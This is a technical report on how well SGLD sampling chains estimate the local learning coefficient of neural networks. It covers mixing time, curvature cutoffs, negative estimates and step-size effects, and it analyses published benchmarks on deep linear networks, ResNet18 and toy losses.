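The Fisher information plays the same role here as the squared gradient does in optimization. A small gradient means that a point is nearly stationary, but the point may not be the global minimum. Similarly, a small Fisher information means only that μ has nearly the right shape wherever it has mass.

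The theorem assumes only that ∇U is Lipschitz with constant h_max. After on the order of h_max²d²/τ² steps, the distribution of ULA's position at a random time during the run has Fisher information at most τ. Choosing a random time averages the distribution over the run, which suits λ̂ because it is also an average over the run.

The guarantee holds despite high barriers because the Fisher information can be small even when μ misses an entire mode. Suppose π is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred 10 standard deviations apart, and μ is one of them. Half of the target's mass is missing, so the total variation distance is about ½. But μ/π is almost constant across the Gaussian that μ covers and changes only in the gap, where μ has almost no mass, so the Fisher information is about 0.00002. A single Gaussian whose variance is 10% too large has a Fisher information of 0.009,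 about 400 times as much.

A small Fisher information therefore shows that the local shape is right, but not that separate basins have the right weights. That is close to what a local estimate needs, but the Fisher information is insensitive to errors in flat directions. If the variance in a direction is v times its target value, that direction contributes h(v − 1)²/v, where h is the curvature of U. In an exactly flat direction with γ = 1, a variance 90% below target contributes 8.1. At nβ = 72,382, a 1% error in a direction of loss curvature 1 contributes about the same. A chain can therefore have a small Fisher information relative to nβ when it has barely spread out in the flat directions.

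With 100 directions of curvature 1, ruling out a 10% variance error requires about 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants, whereas the chain actually relaxes in about 20.

*Fisher information lower bounds for sampling* (2022) proves that reaching moderate Fisher information is as hard as finding an approximate stationary point, and that averaged ULA is optimal in this regime. Its lower bound for very small Fisher information uses a target with a hidden bump of large mass. *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) gives the best current upper bound. Its algorithm splits the problem into strongly log-concave subproblems, each needing about d^(1/3) gradients, up to logarithmic factors. That algorithm is not SGLD, so the bound does not apply to the chains that people use to estimate λ.

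### The time window for a local estimate

Slow mixing between basins does no harm if the user wants the distribution within one basin. The chain then has to satisfy

relaxation time ≪ diffusion time of the run ≪ exit time.

Such a chain approximates a quasi-stationary distribution. A distribution on a basin is quasi-stationary if a chain started from it still has that distribution at every later time, conditional on not having left the basin. The density of a quasi-stationary distribution is π times a function that is nearly constant deep in the basin and falls to zero at the edge. If the barrier is several times higher than 1/(nβ), π has little mass near the edge, so the quasi-stationary distribution is almost the same as π restricted to the basin. The temporary distribution of ULA on x⁴ before the chain overflows is of the same kind.

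If the chain starts in its quasi-stationary distribution within the basin, its exit time is exponentially distributed, so its chance of leaving in the next moment does not depend on how long it has already stayed. In a run one tenth as long as the mean exit time, the chain has about a 10% chance of leaving.

No one has yet proved that SGLD converges to this distribution at degenerate minima. Gong and colleagues say their method could treat convergence within one basin, given a suitable partition of the space and suitable boundary conditions, but they do not carry this out.

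The window closes when a basin has both a slow direction and a low barrier. An example is the earlier barrier of 0.0001 at nβ = 72,382, where the mean exit time is 0.24, with one added slow direction that has the same shape at the minimum and the saddle.

| Loss in the slow direction | Relaxation time | Is there a window? |
|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 0.0037 | Yes: a run of 0.03 covers 8 relaxation times and leaves with probability 12% |
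| x⁶ | 0.024 | Barely: a run of 0.08 covers 3 relaxation times and leaves with probability 28% |
| Quadratic, curvature 0.0001, γ = 1 | 0.24 | No: the chain typically leaves before it has settled |

In the last row, the slow direction should contribute 0.44 to λ̂, but that contribution can't be measured reliably within this basin at any run length. An exactly flat direction relaxes even more slowly, but it affects the estimate only if the chain reaches a lower pass or a different λ farther along that direction.

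More data widens the gap between the relaxation times and the exit time, because the exit time grows exponentially with nβ while the relaxation times do not grow. With 10 million examples, the same barrier multiplies the exit time by e^62. With 100,000 examples the factor is only 2.4, so the two basins behave as one region and the coefficient of either alone has little meaning. At nβ = 300, as in *Patterning in Practice*, even a barrier of 0.003 has little effect, and the chain stays local because of the strong pull.

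### Negative estimates

One cause of negative estimates is escape to a lower basin, as in the small-network experiments of Chen, Lau and colleagues. Suppose a fraction f of the recorded samples comes from a basin whose minimum is lower by D and whose coefficient is λ′. Then

λ̂ ≈ (1 − f)λ + f(λ′ − nβD).

With λ = λ′ = 50, D = 0.001 and nβ = 72,382, a chain that spends all its recorded time in the lower basin gives an estimate of −22. A chain that spends only a tenth of that time there gives 43, which looks plausible, so a positive estimate does not prove that the chain stayed in its starting basin. Discarding the first 90% of the run as burn-in makes the problem worse, because if the chain escapes, it will most likely have done so before recording starts.

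The other cause is a start that was not a minimum. No barrier then holds the chain back, and with a weak pull the estimate is too low by

nβ (L_n(w*) − L_min),

where L_min is the loss at the bottom of the basin. A network whose loss is 0.001 above the bottom loses 72. This can easily happen after training with SGD at a constant learning rate. On a quadratic loss, SGD settles at an average excess loss of

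(learning rate) × (trace of the gradient covariance)/(4b).

With a learning rate of 0.01, a trace of 1,000 and batches of 500, the excess is 0.005, which lowers λ̂ by about 360.

The starting point can also be a saddle. In a direction with curvature −a and a weak pull, the chain's distance from the saddle grows by a factor of e every 2/(nβa) of diffusion time. For a = 0.01 that is about 2,000 steps with full gradients. If γ exceeds nβa, the pull holds the chain near the saddle, but the direction still contributes

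−½ · nβa/(γ − nβa).

With nβ = 300, γ = 50,000 and a = 10, each such direction lowers λ̂ by only 0.03, but 1,000 of them would lower it by 32.

The recorded loss can help separate these causes. When a chain escapes over a barrier, its loss drops suddenly from a plateau, at a different time in each chain. If w* was not a minimum and the pull is weak, the loss tends to fall below L_n(w*) early in every chain, unless the increase in loss from the stiff directions hides the fall.

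## How much of the low-loss volume can a short chain reach?

The published chains reach almost none of the low-loss volume. For linear networks with about a million parameters, Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁸, a diffusion time of 0.0025. Where the loss is flat, the chain spreads by √0.0025 = 0.05 in each direction, while the target has a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 flat directions, the chain covers about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ of the target's volume. The estimate λ̂ can still be accurate, because it depends only on the average loss over the chain.

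### What an unfinished chain reports

Start the Langevin diffusion at w* and take one direction in which the loss has curvature a. After diffusion time t the variance in that direction is (1 − e^(−(nβa+γ)t))/(nβa + γ). With a weak pull, the direction therefore contributes

½ (1 − exp(−nβ·a·t))

to λ̂. The formula is a direct calculation from the diffusion equation, not a published finding about SGLD. At a = 1/(nβt) the contribution is 63% of its final value. Directions with much higher curvature count in full, and those with much lower curvature hardly count. An unfinished chain thus reports a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a cutoff of 1/(nβt), with each direction counting ½.

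The formula assumes quadratic directions, a small γ and exact gradients. Minibatch noise multiplies each contribution by 1 + r, as before, but does not change the cutoff. Averaging over the last 10% of the run, as Lau and colleagues do, has the same effect as shortening t by about 5%.

A direction whose curvature a is well below the cutoff contributes ½nβt·a, so a set of such directions contributes ½nβt times the sum of their curvatures. Lau and colleagues observe that a Gaussian perturbation of w* would measure the trace of the Hessian in this way, but object that the posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. However, in directions where the loss has barely affected it, a short chain is itself a Gaussian perturbation with variance t.

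The count resembles effective dimensionality, an older measure of how many parameter directions the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) uses this measure, which is usually computed by summing a/(a + z) over the curvatures a, for some constant z. With z = γ/(nβ), the sum is twice the λ̂ of a fully mixed chain on a quadratic loss. Stopping the chain early replaces γ with roughly 1/t.

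Step size also limits the count at high curvature, because the chain is unstable at curvatures above 4/(nβε). This limit is the cutoff multiplied by four times the number of steps, regardless of ε and nβ. Changing the step size therefore scales both the limit and the cutoff by the same factor, and only more steps can widen the range between them.

### The cutoffs of published runs

The table shows the formula's results for the settings of Lau and colleagues and for one run from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which used 4,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁵. ResNet18 is an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, trained here on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

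| Network | nβ | Diffusion time t | Spread in a flat direction | Cutoff 1/(nβt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 to 10,000 parameters | 8,686 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.023 |
| Linear, 100,000 | 72,382 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.0028 |
| Linear, 1 million | 72,382 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0055 |
| Linear, 10 to 100 million | 72,382 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18, varying learning rate or momentum | 4,621 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
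| ResNet18, varying weight penalty | 4,621 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| Small transformers | 30 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives the Hessian spectrum for linear networks with N layers whose weight matrices share the same singular values, given uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. If the network has learned a map of rank r between spaces of dimension d, with all singular values equal to 1, the Hessian has r² eigenvalues equal to N, (2d − 2r)r equal to 1, and the rest equal to zero. For 10 layers of width 300 and rank 75, 39,375 eigenvalues are 1 or 10 and about 860,000 are zero. At the million-parameter settings, nβt is 181, so every curved direction counts in full and no direction lies near the cutoff of 0.0055.

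The networks that Lau and colleagues sampled may have had quite different curvatures. They say they drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, but at these widths and depths that would make the curvatures many orders of magnitude larger than the stability limit of about 1,100. The actual weights or loss must have had a smaller scale.

The cutoff of 0.36 is much less conveniently placed for ResNet18. In full spectra of image classifiers, such as those in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019), nearly all eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, with a few large outliers. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) describes the typical pattern for C classes as one very large eigenvalue, C − 1 smaller outliers, and a group of C(C − 1) just beyond the main bulk. With ten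 classes, that makes 100 eigenvalues. If exactly these 100 exceeded 0.36, λ̂ would be about 50.

The bulk could easily outweigh these. If one direction in 10,000 had a bulk curvature above the cutoff, those 1,100 directions would add more than 500 to λ̂. Negative curvatures lower λ̂, and a direction with curvature −0.36 subtracts 0.86. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, sometimes found negative eigenvalues even after hundreds of passes through the training data.

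Published top eigenvalues differ too much between networks to settle the matter:

- On CIFAR-10, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) reports a top eigenvalue of about 24 for a wide ResNet without batch normalization, and a ratio of up to 11.4 between the largest and the fifth largest. The fifth is then around 2, still above the cutoff.
- After training the same network with a method that seeks low curvature, the top eigenvalue was 1.0 and the fifth about 0.4. These two directions would contribute 0.47 and 0.33 instead of ½ each.
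- On CIFAR-100, *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports a top eigenvalue of 366 for ResNet-18 after ordinary SGD, measured on test data.

Ghorbani and colleagues also report that batch normalization, which standard ResNets use, pushes the outliers back into the bulk.

The soft count is the trace of a function of the Hessian, and the Lanczos method that Ghorbani and colleagues use can estimate such traces for networks of this size. Estimating the soft count at the checkpoint that supplied λ̂ would show directly how much of λ̂ comes from curvature alone.

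The cutoff's position matters because λ depends only on the exponent, not on the size of the curvatures. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of parameters, and stress that this holds only in the limit of small loss. The soft count, however, can change. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the curvatures in those directions by a factor of 100, which can move them across the cutoff. Lau and colleagues confirmed the invariance in an experiment, as one would expect if the important curvatures stayed on the same side of the cutoff.

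Training can also move curvatures across the cutoff. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the top eigenvalue of each layer's Hessian fell as ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. If the curvatures near 0.36 fell too, λ̂ would fall even if λ stayed the same.

### A regular model with a large shortfall

Polynomial regression shows that estimates of λ can be low without degeneracy. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 points. The model is regular, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and lowest for the narrowest range of inputs. The population loss is non-degenerate even when the inputs are restricted to an interval, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. This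 contradicts Lakkapragada's explanation that the restriction makes the model singular.

Small curvatures are a simpler explanation. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x^i affects the output by at most 2^(−i). The chain used a pull of strength γ = 1 and a diffusion time of 2. Both matter, because the pull halves the contribution of a direction at curvature 0.012 and the run length sets a cutoff at 0.006. For uniform inputs, squared error and β = 1/log n, the pull alone keeps λ̂ below 1.5 at every degree, however long the chain runs, while the true λ is about 50 at degree 100.

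In the same paper, estimates for a factorized linear model came much closer to theory. For matrices of width 100 and rank r, the theoretical value is λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve was 87r − 0.43r² plus a constant. A pull of γ = 1 would cause a shortfall of this size if the curvatures were all about 0.08.

### Why the chain need not tour the minima

The main argument for short chains is that the loss is constant along a stratum. Moving along the stratum does not change the average loss, so the chain only has to equilibrate across it, which happens quickly when the valley is steep.

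The defence holds for a smooth set of minima with curvature in every perpendicular direction, even if the loss rises more steeply in some places than in others, as long as it rises with the same power everywhere along the set and the curvatures stay above the cutoff. In the 10-layer example, the chain has run for about 90 relaxation times in a direction of curvature 1.

Deep linear networks are especially favourable to this defence. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks is always half the local codimension, which is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest nearby set of minima. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. At a smooth point of a linear network's set of minima, λ is therefore half the number of curved directions, so a sampler that only counted curved directions would pass the benchmark. A network with λ below the upper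 bound would be a harder test.

### Where the defence fails

The argument requires equilibrium across the stratum, which takes longer if the loss rises slowly. Before the chain has felt the loss, its position in a direction is Gaussian with variance t. A loss of x^(2k) then contributes about

nβ · (2k − 1)!! · t^k,

where (2k − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 1. For small t this is far below the correct 1/(2k). The table gives the contribution at the end of two of the runs above.

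| Loss in the direction | Correct contribution | Linear network, 1 million parameters | ResNet18, t = 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| x²/200 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.014 |
| x⁴ | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| x⁶ | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.000015 |

At the ResNet settings, a quartic direction would need a coefficient of about 50 to noticeably affect the chain. Samples from a chain this short therefore cannot be used to distinguish x⁴ from a flat direction, although λ is meant to reflect that difference.

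A very small signal is also easy to lose among other errors. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), SGLD gave usable estimates for a whole small network and for one of its blocks. But the estimate for a single dead unit alone, whose direction is flat to higher order, was negative, and no setting fixed it. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that even a slight error in the starting loss hides a contribution of 0.02 or less.

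Starting points where many sets of minima cross are even harder. Hitchcock and Hoogland call such parameters special, and build them by giving every layer the same low rank. In the example with 10 layers, width 300 and rank 75, Aoyagi's formula, which they restate, gives λ ≈ 33,610. Curved directions account for 19,688 of this, and the remaining 41% comes from directions with zero curvature.

The extreme case is a network that has learned the zero function with all weights at zero. Nothing is curved there, and all of λ comes from the product of the N weight matrices. For square layers of width d, λ is about (N + 1)d²/(4N). While the chain spreads freely, each weight has variance t and the average of half the squared error is exactly

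½ d (dt)^N,

for uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. With 10 layers of width 100, λ is 2,750. After t = 0.0025 the chain reports 3.5. Doubling the diffusion time to 0.0049 would bring the free spread to the point where nβ times the loss matches λ. The tenth power makes the onset abrupt, unlike the gradual soft count for quadratic directions. At width 300 the chain gets there by t = 0.0018, within the length of the run.

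Narrow networks therefore need longer runs. With five layers, the time required rises from 0.004 at width 50 to 0.027 at width 5. This may partly explain why Hitchcock and Hoogland found SGLD estimates accurate at generic parameters but too low and more variable at special ones, where they used widths of 5 to 50. It cannot be the full explanation, because larger steps, which lengthen the diffusion time, mainly caused more numerical failures in their experiments.

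Crossings away from the starting point, such as the one on x₁⁴x₂², cause a different problem. The loss is constant along the arm leading to the crossing, but its shape across the arm changes at the crossing, so equilibrium across the arm is not enough to detect the lower λ there.

### What a perfect sampler would still get wrong

Some of the gap between λ̂ and λ has nothing to do with the chain. For x²y² on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the integral Z can be worked out for large nβ:

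Z ≈ √(π/(nβ)) · (log nβ + 1.96).

Taking −d log Z/d log(nβ), as in the introduction, gives

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log nβ + 1.96).

With nβ = 72,382, exact samples therefore give an estimate of 0.42, although λ is 0.5. The shortfall comes from the multiplicity m. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy contains a term −(m − 1) log log n, which lowers λ̂ by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). More steps do not reduce this error, and more data reduces it very slowly. With n = 10¹² the estimate is 0.46, and getting within 1% of 0.5 would take an nβ of about 10⁸⁶.

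For m = 2, the reduction is less than 0.1 at nβ = 72,382. This is too small to notice in a network whose λ is in the thousands, but it is large relative to the λ of a toy model or a single unit. In those cases it could be mistaken for the error from incomplete mixing, which usually has the same sign. Running the chain longer distinguishes the two, since only the mixing error shrinks.

The size of the region matters too. On a square of half-width r, nβr⁴ replaces nβ in the formula, so exact samples from a square of half-width 0.3 give 0.38 instead of 0.42. A finite-n correction for a short chain therefore requires knowing the region the chain has covered.

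### The effective support

Hitchcock and Hoogland call this region the effective support of the chain, and what determines it is still an open problem.

The quadratic calculation gives a partial answer. In a direction with curvature a well above the cutoff, the region the chain reaches has width 1/√(nβa), the same as under the target. In a flat direction, the width is √t. With γ = 1 and t = 0.0025, the nominal pull narrows the spread in flat directions by less than 0.1%. A fully mixed chain would need γ = 400 to have the same width in those directions, or about 1,700 at the ResNet settings.

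This weakens the evidence for Lau and colleagues' conjecture that the Gaussian pull can recover the local coefficient. They say that all their empirical findings suggest it can, but in those runs the chain stayed near w* because it was short. The accuracy of their estimates is evidence that short chains work, but little evidence of what exact samples at γ = 1 would give.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* uses the localization radius to set the scale and chain length to check that the estimate is stable at that scale. This separation works only if γt is well above 1. In the million-parameter runs γt is 0.0025, so a longer chain measures a larger region. Raising γ to about 1/t would let the localizing pull determine the region's size again while barely changing the curvature cutoff, because γ/(nβ) would then be about 1/(nβt).

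In the 10-layer example, the chain moves only 0.05 along each of the 860,000 flat directions, but together these moves take it about 46 from w*. The flat and curved directions can be treated as fixed only if the set of minima hardly bends over that distance. The Hessian at w* does not determine how much the set bends.

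## Do measured values follow the learning coefficient or the sampler's settings?

A published value of λ̂ may estimate λ, the volume exponent in the limit of small loss. It may instead describe the low-loss volume at one finite scale, which depends on nβ and γ. Or it may depend on the chain's step size and how far the chain travelled before it stopped. Changing the sampler's settings would affect λ̂ differently under each interpretation.

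| Change | Estimate of λ | Finite-scale volume | Property of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps, same number of them | No change | No change | Usually lower |
| More steps | No change | No change | Usually higher, until the chain settles |
| Stronger pull γ | No change | Changes | No change while γ × diffusion time is far below 1 |
| Larger nβ | Slowly approaches λ | Counts curvatures down to about γ/(nβ) | Counts curvatures down to about 1/(nβ × diffusion time) |

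At a smooth minimum whose nonzero curvatures all lie far above both cutoffs, every reading gives the same value, half the number of curved directions. Agreement with a known λ at one setting is therefore not enough to distinguish the readings.

### The first large benchmark

In 2023–24, Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with theory on deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They drew the weights at random, reduced the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half, and used the network's own outputs as labels, so that the random weights were an exact minimum. The estimates were close to the values from Aoyagi's formula in all six size classes, and they stayed close when the researchers first ran SGD to find the minimum.

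Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings once per size class, following recommendations they had developed largely on deep linear networks. The step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the smallest classes to 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the largest. The benchmark shows that good settings exist for these networks, but it is weak evidence that the same recommendations lead to good settings for other architectures. The average acceptance probability varied considerably between networks in the same class, which suggests that one step size did not suit them all.

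Some chains also diverged. The published results cover 99 or 100 networks in each of the four smaller classes, 93 at 10 million parameters and 54 at 100 million. The lower counts are due to both limited computing time and failed chains. If chains failed mostly on networks with high curvature, the remaining networks were the easier cases.

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out another problem with the reference value. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all of a network's global minima, but a randomly drawn minimum can have a larger one. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small but said they did not know.

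The formula can substantially underestimate λ. In the earlier example of 10 layers of width 300 whose product has rank 75, suppose only one layer has reduced rank. Changes to that layer can then move the product in every direction, so the loss constrains all 90,000 entries of the product and λ is exactly 45,000. The formula gives 33,610. Compared with that value, a correct estimate would appear 34% too high, and an estimate about 25% too low would appear correct. Errors of this size are hard to see on the logarithmic axes of the main plot.

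### Exact values at two kinds of minima

Hitchcock and Hoogland's 2025 benchmark removes this ambiguity by using deep linear networks whose learning coefficient, λ, is known. At a minimum of such a network, λ depends only on the ranks of the products of consecutive layers. They build each network from matrices of zeros and ones with known ranks, then apply a random change of basis between layers, which alters the weights but preserves every rank, and therefore λ.

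At the special minima, every such product has the lowest possible rank, and Aoyagi's formula is exact. Generic minima require solving a series of integer optimization problems, which becomes infeasible beyond about 10,000 parameters. The tests on networks of up to 100 million parameters therefore cover only special minima.

Each estimate came from a single chain of 50,000 steps, with n = 1,000,000, batches of 500 and γ = 1. Besides SGLD, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested four other samplers:

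- SGHMC, which adds momentum.
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and a friction that adjusts during the run.
- RMSPropSGLD, which divides each parameter's step size by the recent typical size of its gradient.
- AdamSGLD, which does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.

Every sampler had a step size at which its average error was close to zero. This is weak evidence that the estimates follow λ, because with a fixed number of steps they tend to go from too low to too high as the step size grows. The average error therefore has to cross zero somewhere, even if the sampler never gets close to π. An estimate that follows λ should stay near the true value over a wide range of step sizes.

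By this test, plain SGLD does poorly on the large special networks. Many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Those runs would probably have given the largest overestimates, so excluding them may partly explain the near-zero error.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

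Part of this advantage may come from automatic tuning, because RMSPropSGLD rescales its steps to each network's gradients, while SGLD uses the same step size on every network in a sweep. In the 10-million-parameter class, those networks have layer widths from 500 to 2,000 and depths from 2 to 20. RMSPropSGLD probably does not adapt to the flat directions specifically, because the random change of basis spreads them across all the weights. Tuning SGLD separately for each network would show how much of the advantage remains.

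The RMSPropSGLD implementation also omits the drift term that position-dependent step sizes require, so the accuracy of its λ̂ is not evidence of how faithfully it samples π.

Small networks, where both kinds of minima have known values, give a different ranking of the samplers.

| Sampler | Generic minima | Special minima |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, more variable |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, more variable |
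| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Too high | At most slightly too high, more variable |

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. They chose the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy, which is only possible when λ is known. Even with that step size, the error depends on the kind of minimum. If a network moved from a generic minimum to a special one, both samplers would exaggerate the fall in λ, SGLD because it underestimates λ at the special minimum and RMSPropSGLD because it overestimates λ at the generic one.

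Another error could arise because the published formula subtracts the loss of the first minibatch at w*, not the loss over the full dataset. With noiseless labels, the minibatch loss is exactly zero, so there is no error. With noisy labels, the minibatch's random error remains in λ̂ however long the chain runs. At these settings, the resulting error in λ̂ is about 3,200 times the standard deviation of the loss across examples.

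Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the learning coefficient of one attention head in a four-layer language model throughout training, sampling only that head's weights. They used four step sizes, from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, whose curves were inconsistent and whose recorded losses had more spikes. With the number of steps fixed, the nominal diffusion time varies 30-fold across the four step sizes, so the agreement is some evidence that RMSPropSGLD's curve doesn't only reflect its settings. However, the head's true λ is unknown, and the curves would also be stable if the estimates measured volume at a finite scale.

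### Separating the chain, the scale and the limit

Cai's *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (June 2026) distinguishes three targets for an estimator that Imai proposed in 2019, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, which needs no starting loss. The targets correspond closely to the three readings. The first is this scaled variance along the path the chain took. If the chain mixes and its steps are small enough, it approaches the second target, the scaled variance under π, which still depends on nβ and γ. The second approaches the third, λ, only if w* is a minimum, the samples stay local and nβ goes to infinity.

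An exactly linear loss, L(w) = g·(w − w*), shows how far a finite-scale value can be from any learning coefficient. The sampler's target is a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction, centred a distance nβ‖g‖/γ downhill from w*. The usual estimator gives −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, and the variance estimator gives the same value with a positive sign. The loss has no minimum and no curvature, so both values depend only on the slope and the sampler's settings.

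With nβ = 72,382, γ = 1 and a slope of only 0.0001, exact sampling gives estimates of −52 and +52. Raising γ to 100 shrinks both to about 0.5 in magnitude. A short chain with a diffusion time of 0.0025, as in the million-parameter runs of Lau and colleagues, barely moves downhill, and the usual estimator gives about −0.07.

Cai also ran chains on x² and x²y², both of which have λ = 0.5, with exact gradients and nβ = 10,000. On x², with exact losses and the true minimum as the baseline, the usual estimator gave 0.528, close to the 0.526 that the formula for the step-size error predicts. On x²y², it gave 0.398, with a standard deviation of 0.042 between trials, compared with 0.430 for exact samples from π. The results are closer to the finite-scale values, adjusted for step size, than to λ.

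Adding noise to the recorded losses made the simpler estimators useless. On x², using the lowest noisy loss as the baseline gave an estimate of 11.0, and the uncorrected variance gave 6.8. The noise alone contributes 6.25 to the variance. Estimating this contribution from several independent minibatches at each state and subtracting it lowered the variance estimate to 0.58.

The step-size sweep on x²y² is the most direct test of the chain reading. The table gives the step sizes converted to this report's notation. Every chain took 100,000 steps.

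| Step size ε | Diffusion time | λ̂, with standard deviation over five trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 3.31 ± 0.80 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.25 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.40 ± 0.04 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 0.45 ± 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.52 ± 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |

The first value is high because the chain starts at (0.2, 0.2), above the valley floor, and hardly moves. After that, the average rises with the step size and passes both the finite-scale value of 0.43 and the λ of 0.5 without clearly levelling off at either. With five trials per row, the data can't rule out a short plateau. A user who tuned the step size to match the known λ of 0.5 would choose about 10⁻⁴, where the value is right only because the steps are too large.

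The same paper varies the width of the Gaussian pull, 1/√γ. As the width increased from 1 to 50, λ̂ on x²y² stayed between 0.39 and 0.40, but with exact samples it would have risen from 0.41 to 0.46. A likely reason is the chain's diffusion time of 1. The chain can spread only about 1 unit along a valley, so widening the pull further makes little difference. An estimate that stays constant as γ changes may therefore result from a chain that is too short, rather than from the estimate following the learning coefficient.

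### Evidence from a trained image classifier

Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and sampled around each checkpoint with five chains. Here the finite-scale reading fits well. The chains' typical distance from the checkpoint matched the width of the pull to within about 1%, so γ rather than run length determined the region. At epoch 40, the corrected variance estimate was 65, 180, 463 and 840 as the width doubled three times. An eightfold change in an arbitrary setting changed the value 13-fold. (The step size was fixed, so step-size error may also have varied with the width.)

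At the main width, evaluation noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100, even though each recorded loss was an average over 32,768 sampled examples. Because this share changed, correcting for the noise reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected variance fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected variance rose from 180 to 228.

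The usual estimator uses a mean, which averages out evaluation noise, so these percentages do not apply to it, but they indicate how much averaging it needs. With a single minibatch of 512 examples per step, the same noise would give each recorded loss a standard deviation of about 200 in units of λ̂. An average over 300 recorded steps would still have a random error of about 12.

The usual estimator had a different problem, which was that its results depended on the baseline. After one epoch, far from a minimum, it gave −3,161. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rose by 121 when the baseline was the checkpoint's own loss, fell by 26 when it was the lowest loss on the chain's path, and fell by 412 when it was a fixed value from the last checkpoint. All three used the same samples, so the choice of baseline alone determined which checkpoint appeared more complex.

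### Do rankings survive when absolute values do not?

Many applications only compare values of λ̂ with one another. Elliott and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to reach a goal on a grid. Their theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (the shortfall from the best possible expected reward) to complex policies with low regret. In the experiments, regret fell in sudden steps while λ̂ rose. This conclusion would hold even if every value of λ̂ were too high by the same factor.

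Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how many pairs of networks had λ̂ values in the right order. With RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, the ordering was already good at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This would happen if a chain missed a similar share of λ in every network.

However, the networks in each class differ greatly in size, which makes them easy to rank. In the 10-million-parameter class, λ grows roughly as the square of the layer width, and the widths vary fourfold. By a rough calculation, ranking the networks by width alone would put more than 90% of pairs in the right order. Checkpoints of one network are harder to rank because they are all the same size. The construction also keeps the nonzero singular values of every product of layers between 0.37 and 2.7, so curvatures are on a similar scale in all the networks.

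A fair comparison requires equal settings, so Lau and colleagues calibrated the sampler once for each set of ResNet18 experiments and used the same settings at every checkpoint. But even with equal settings, the sampler can rank two minima in the wrong order. By the soft count of curvatures, a chain with the ResNet18 cutoff of 0.36 would give 47 for a minimum with 100 directions of curvature 1, and 13 for one with 200 directions of curvature 0.05, although the true values of λ are 50 and 100. For the order to be reliable, the estimates have to include a similar share of the curved directions in both networks, which is likely if their Hessian spectra have similar shapes around the cutoff. The errors from step size and minibatch noise also have to differ between the networks by less than λ does.

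It is unclear whether the ResNet18 results reflect changes in λ. Lau and colleagues found that training with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum lowered λ̂ and raised test accuracy. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and manually removed the few negative or diverged estimates. But the training settings also affect curvature. Gradient descent is unstable in directions with curvature above 2 divided by the learning rate, so raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.2 lowers that limit from 400 to 10. If the smaller curvatures also fell, λ̂ could fall without any change in λ.

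A similar doubt applies to Lau and colleagues' comparison of two optimizers on MNIST, which found lower learning coefficient estimates for entropy-SGD than for ordinary SGD. Entropy-SGD searches for minima with a large low-loss volume at a chosen scale, so the finite-scale reading also predicts lower estimates.

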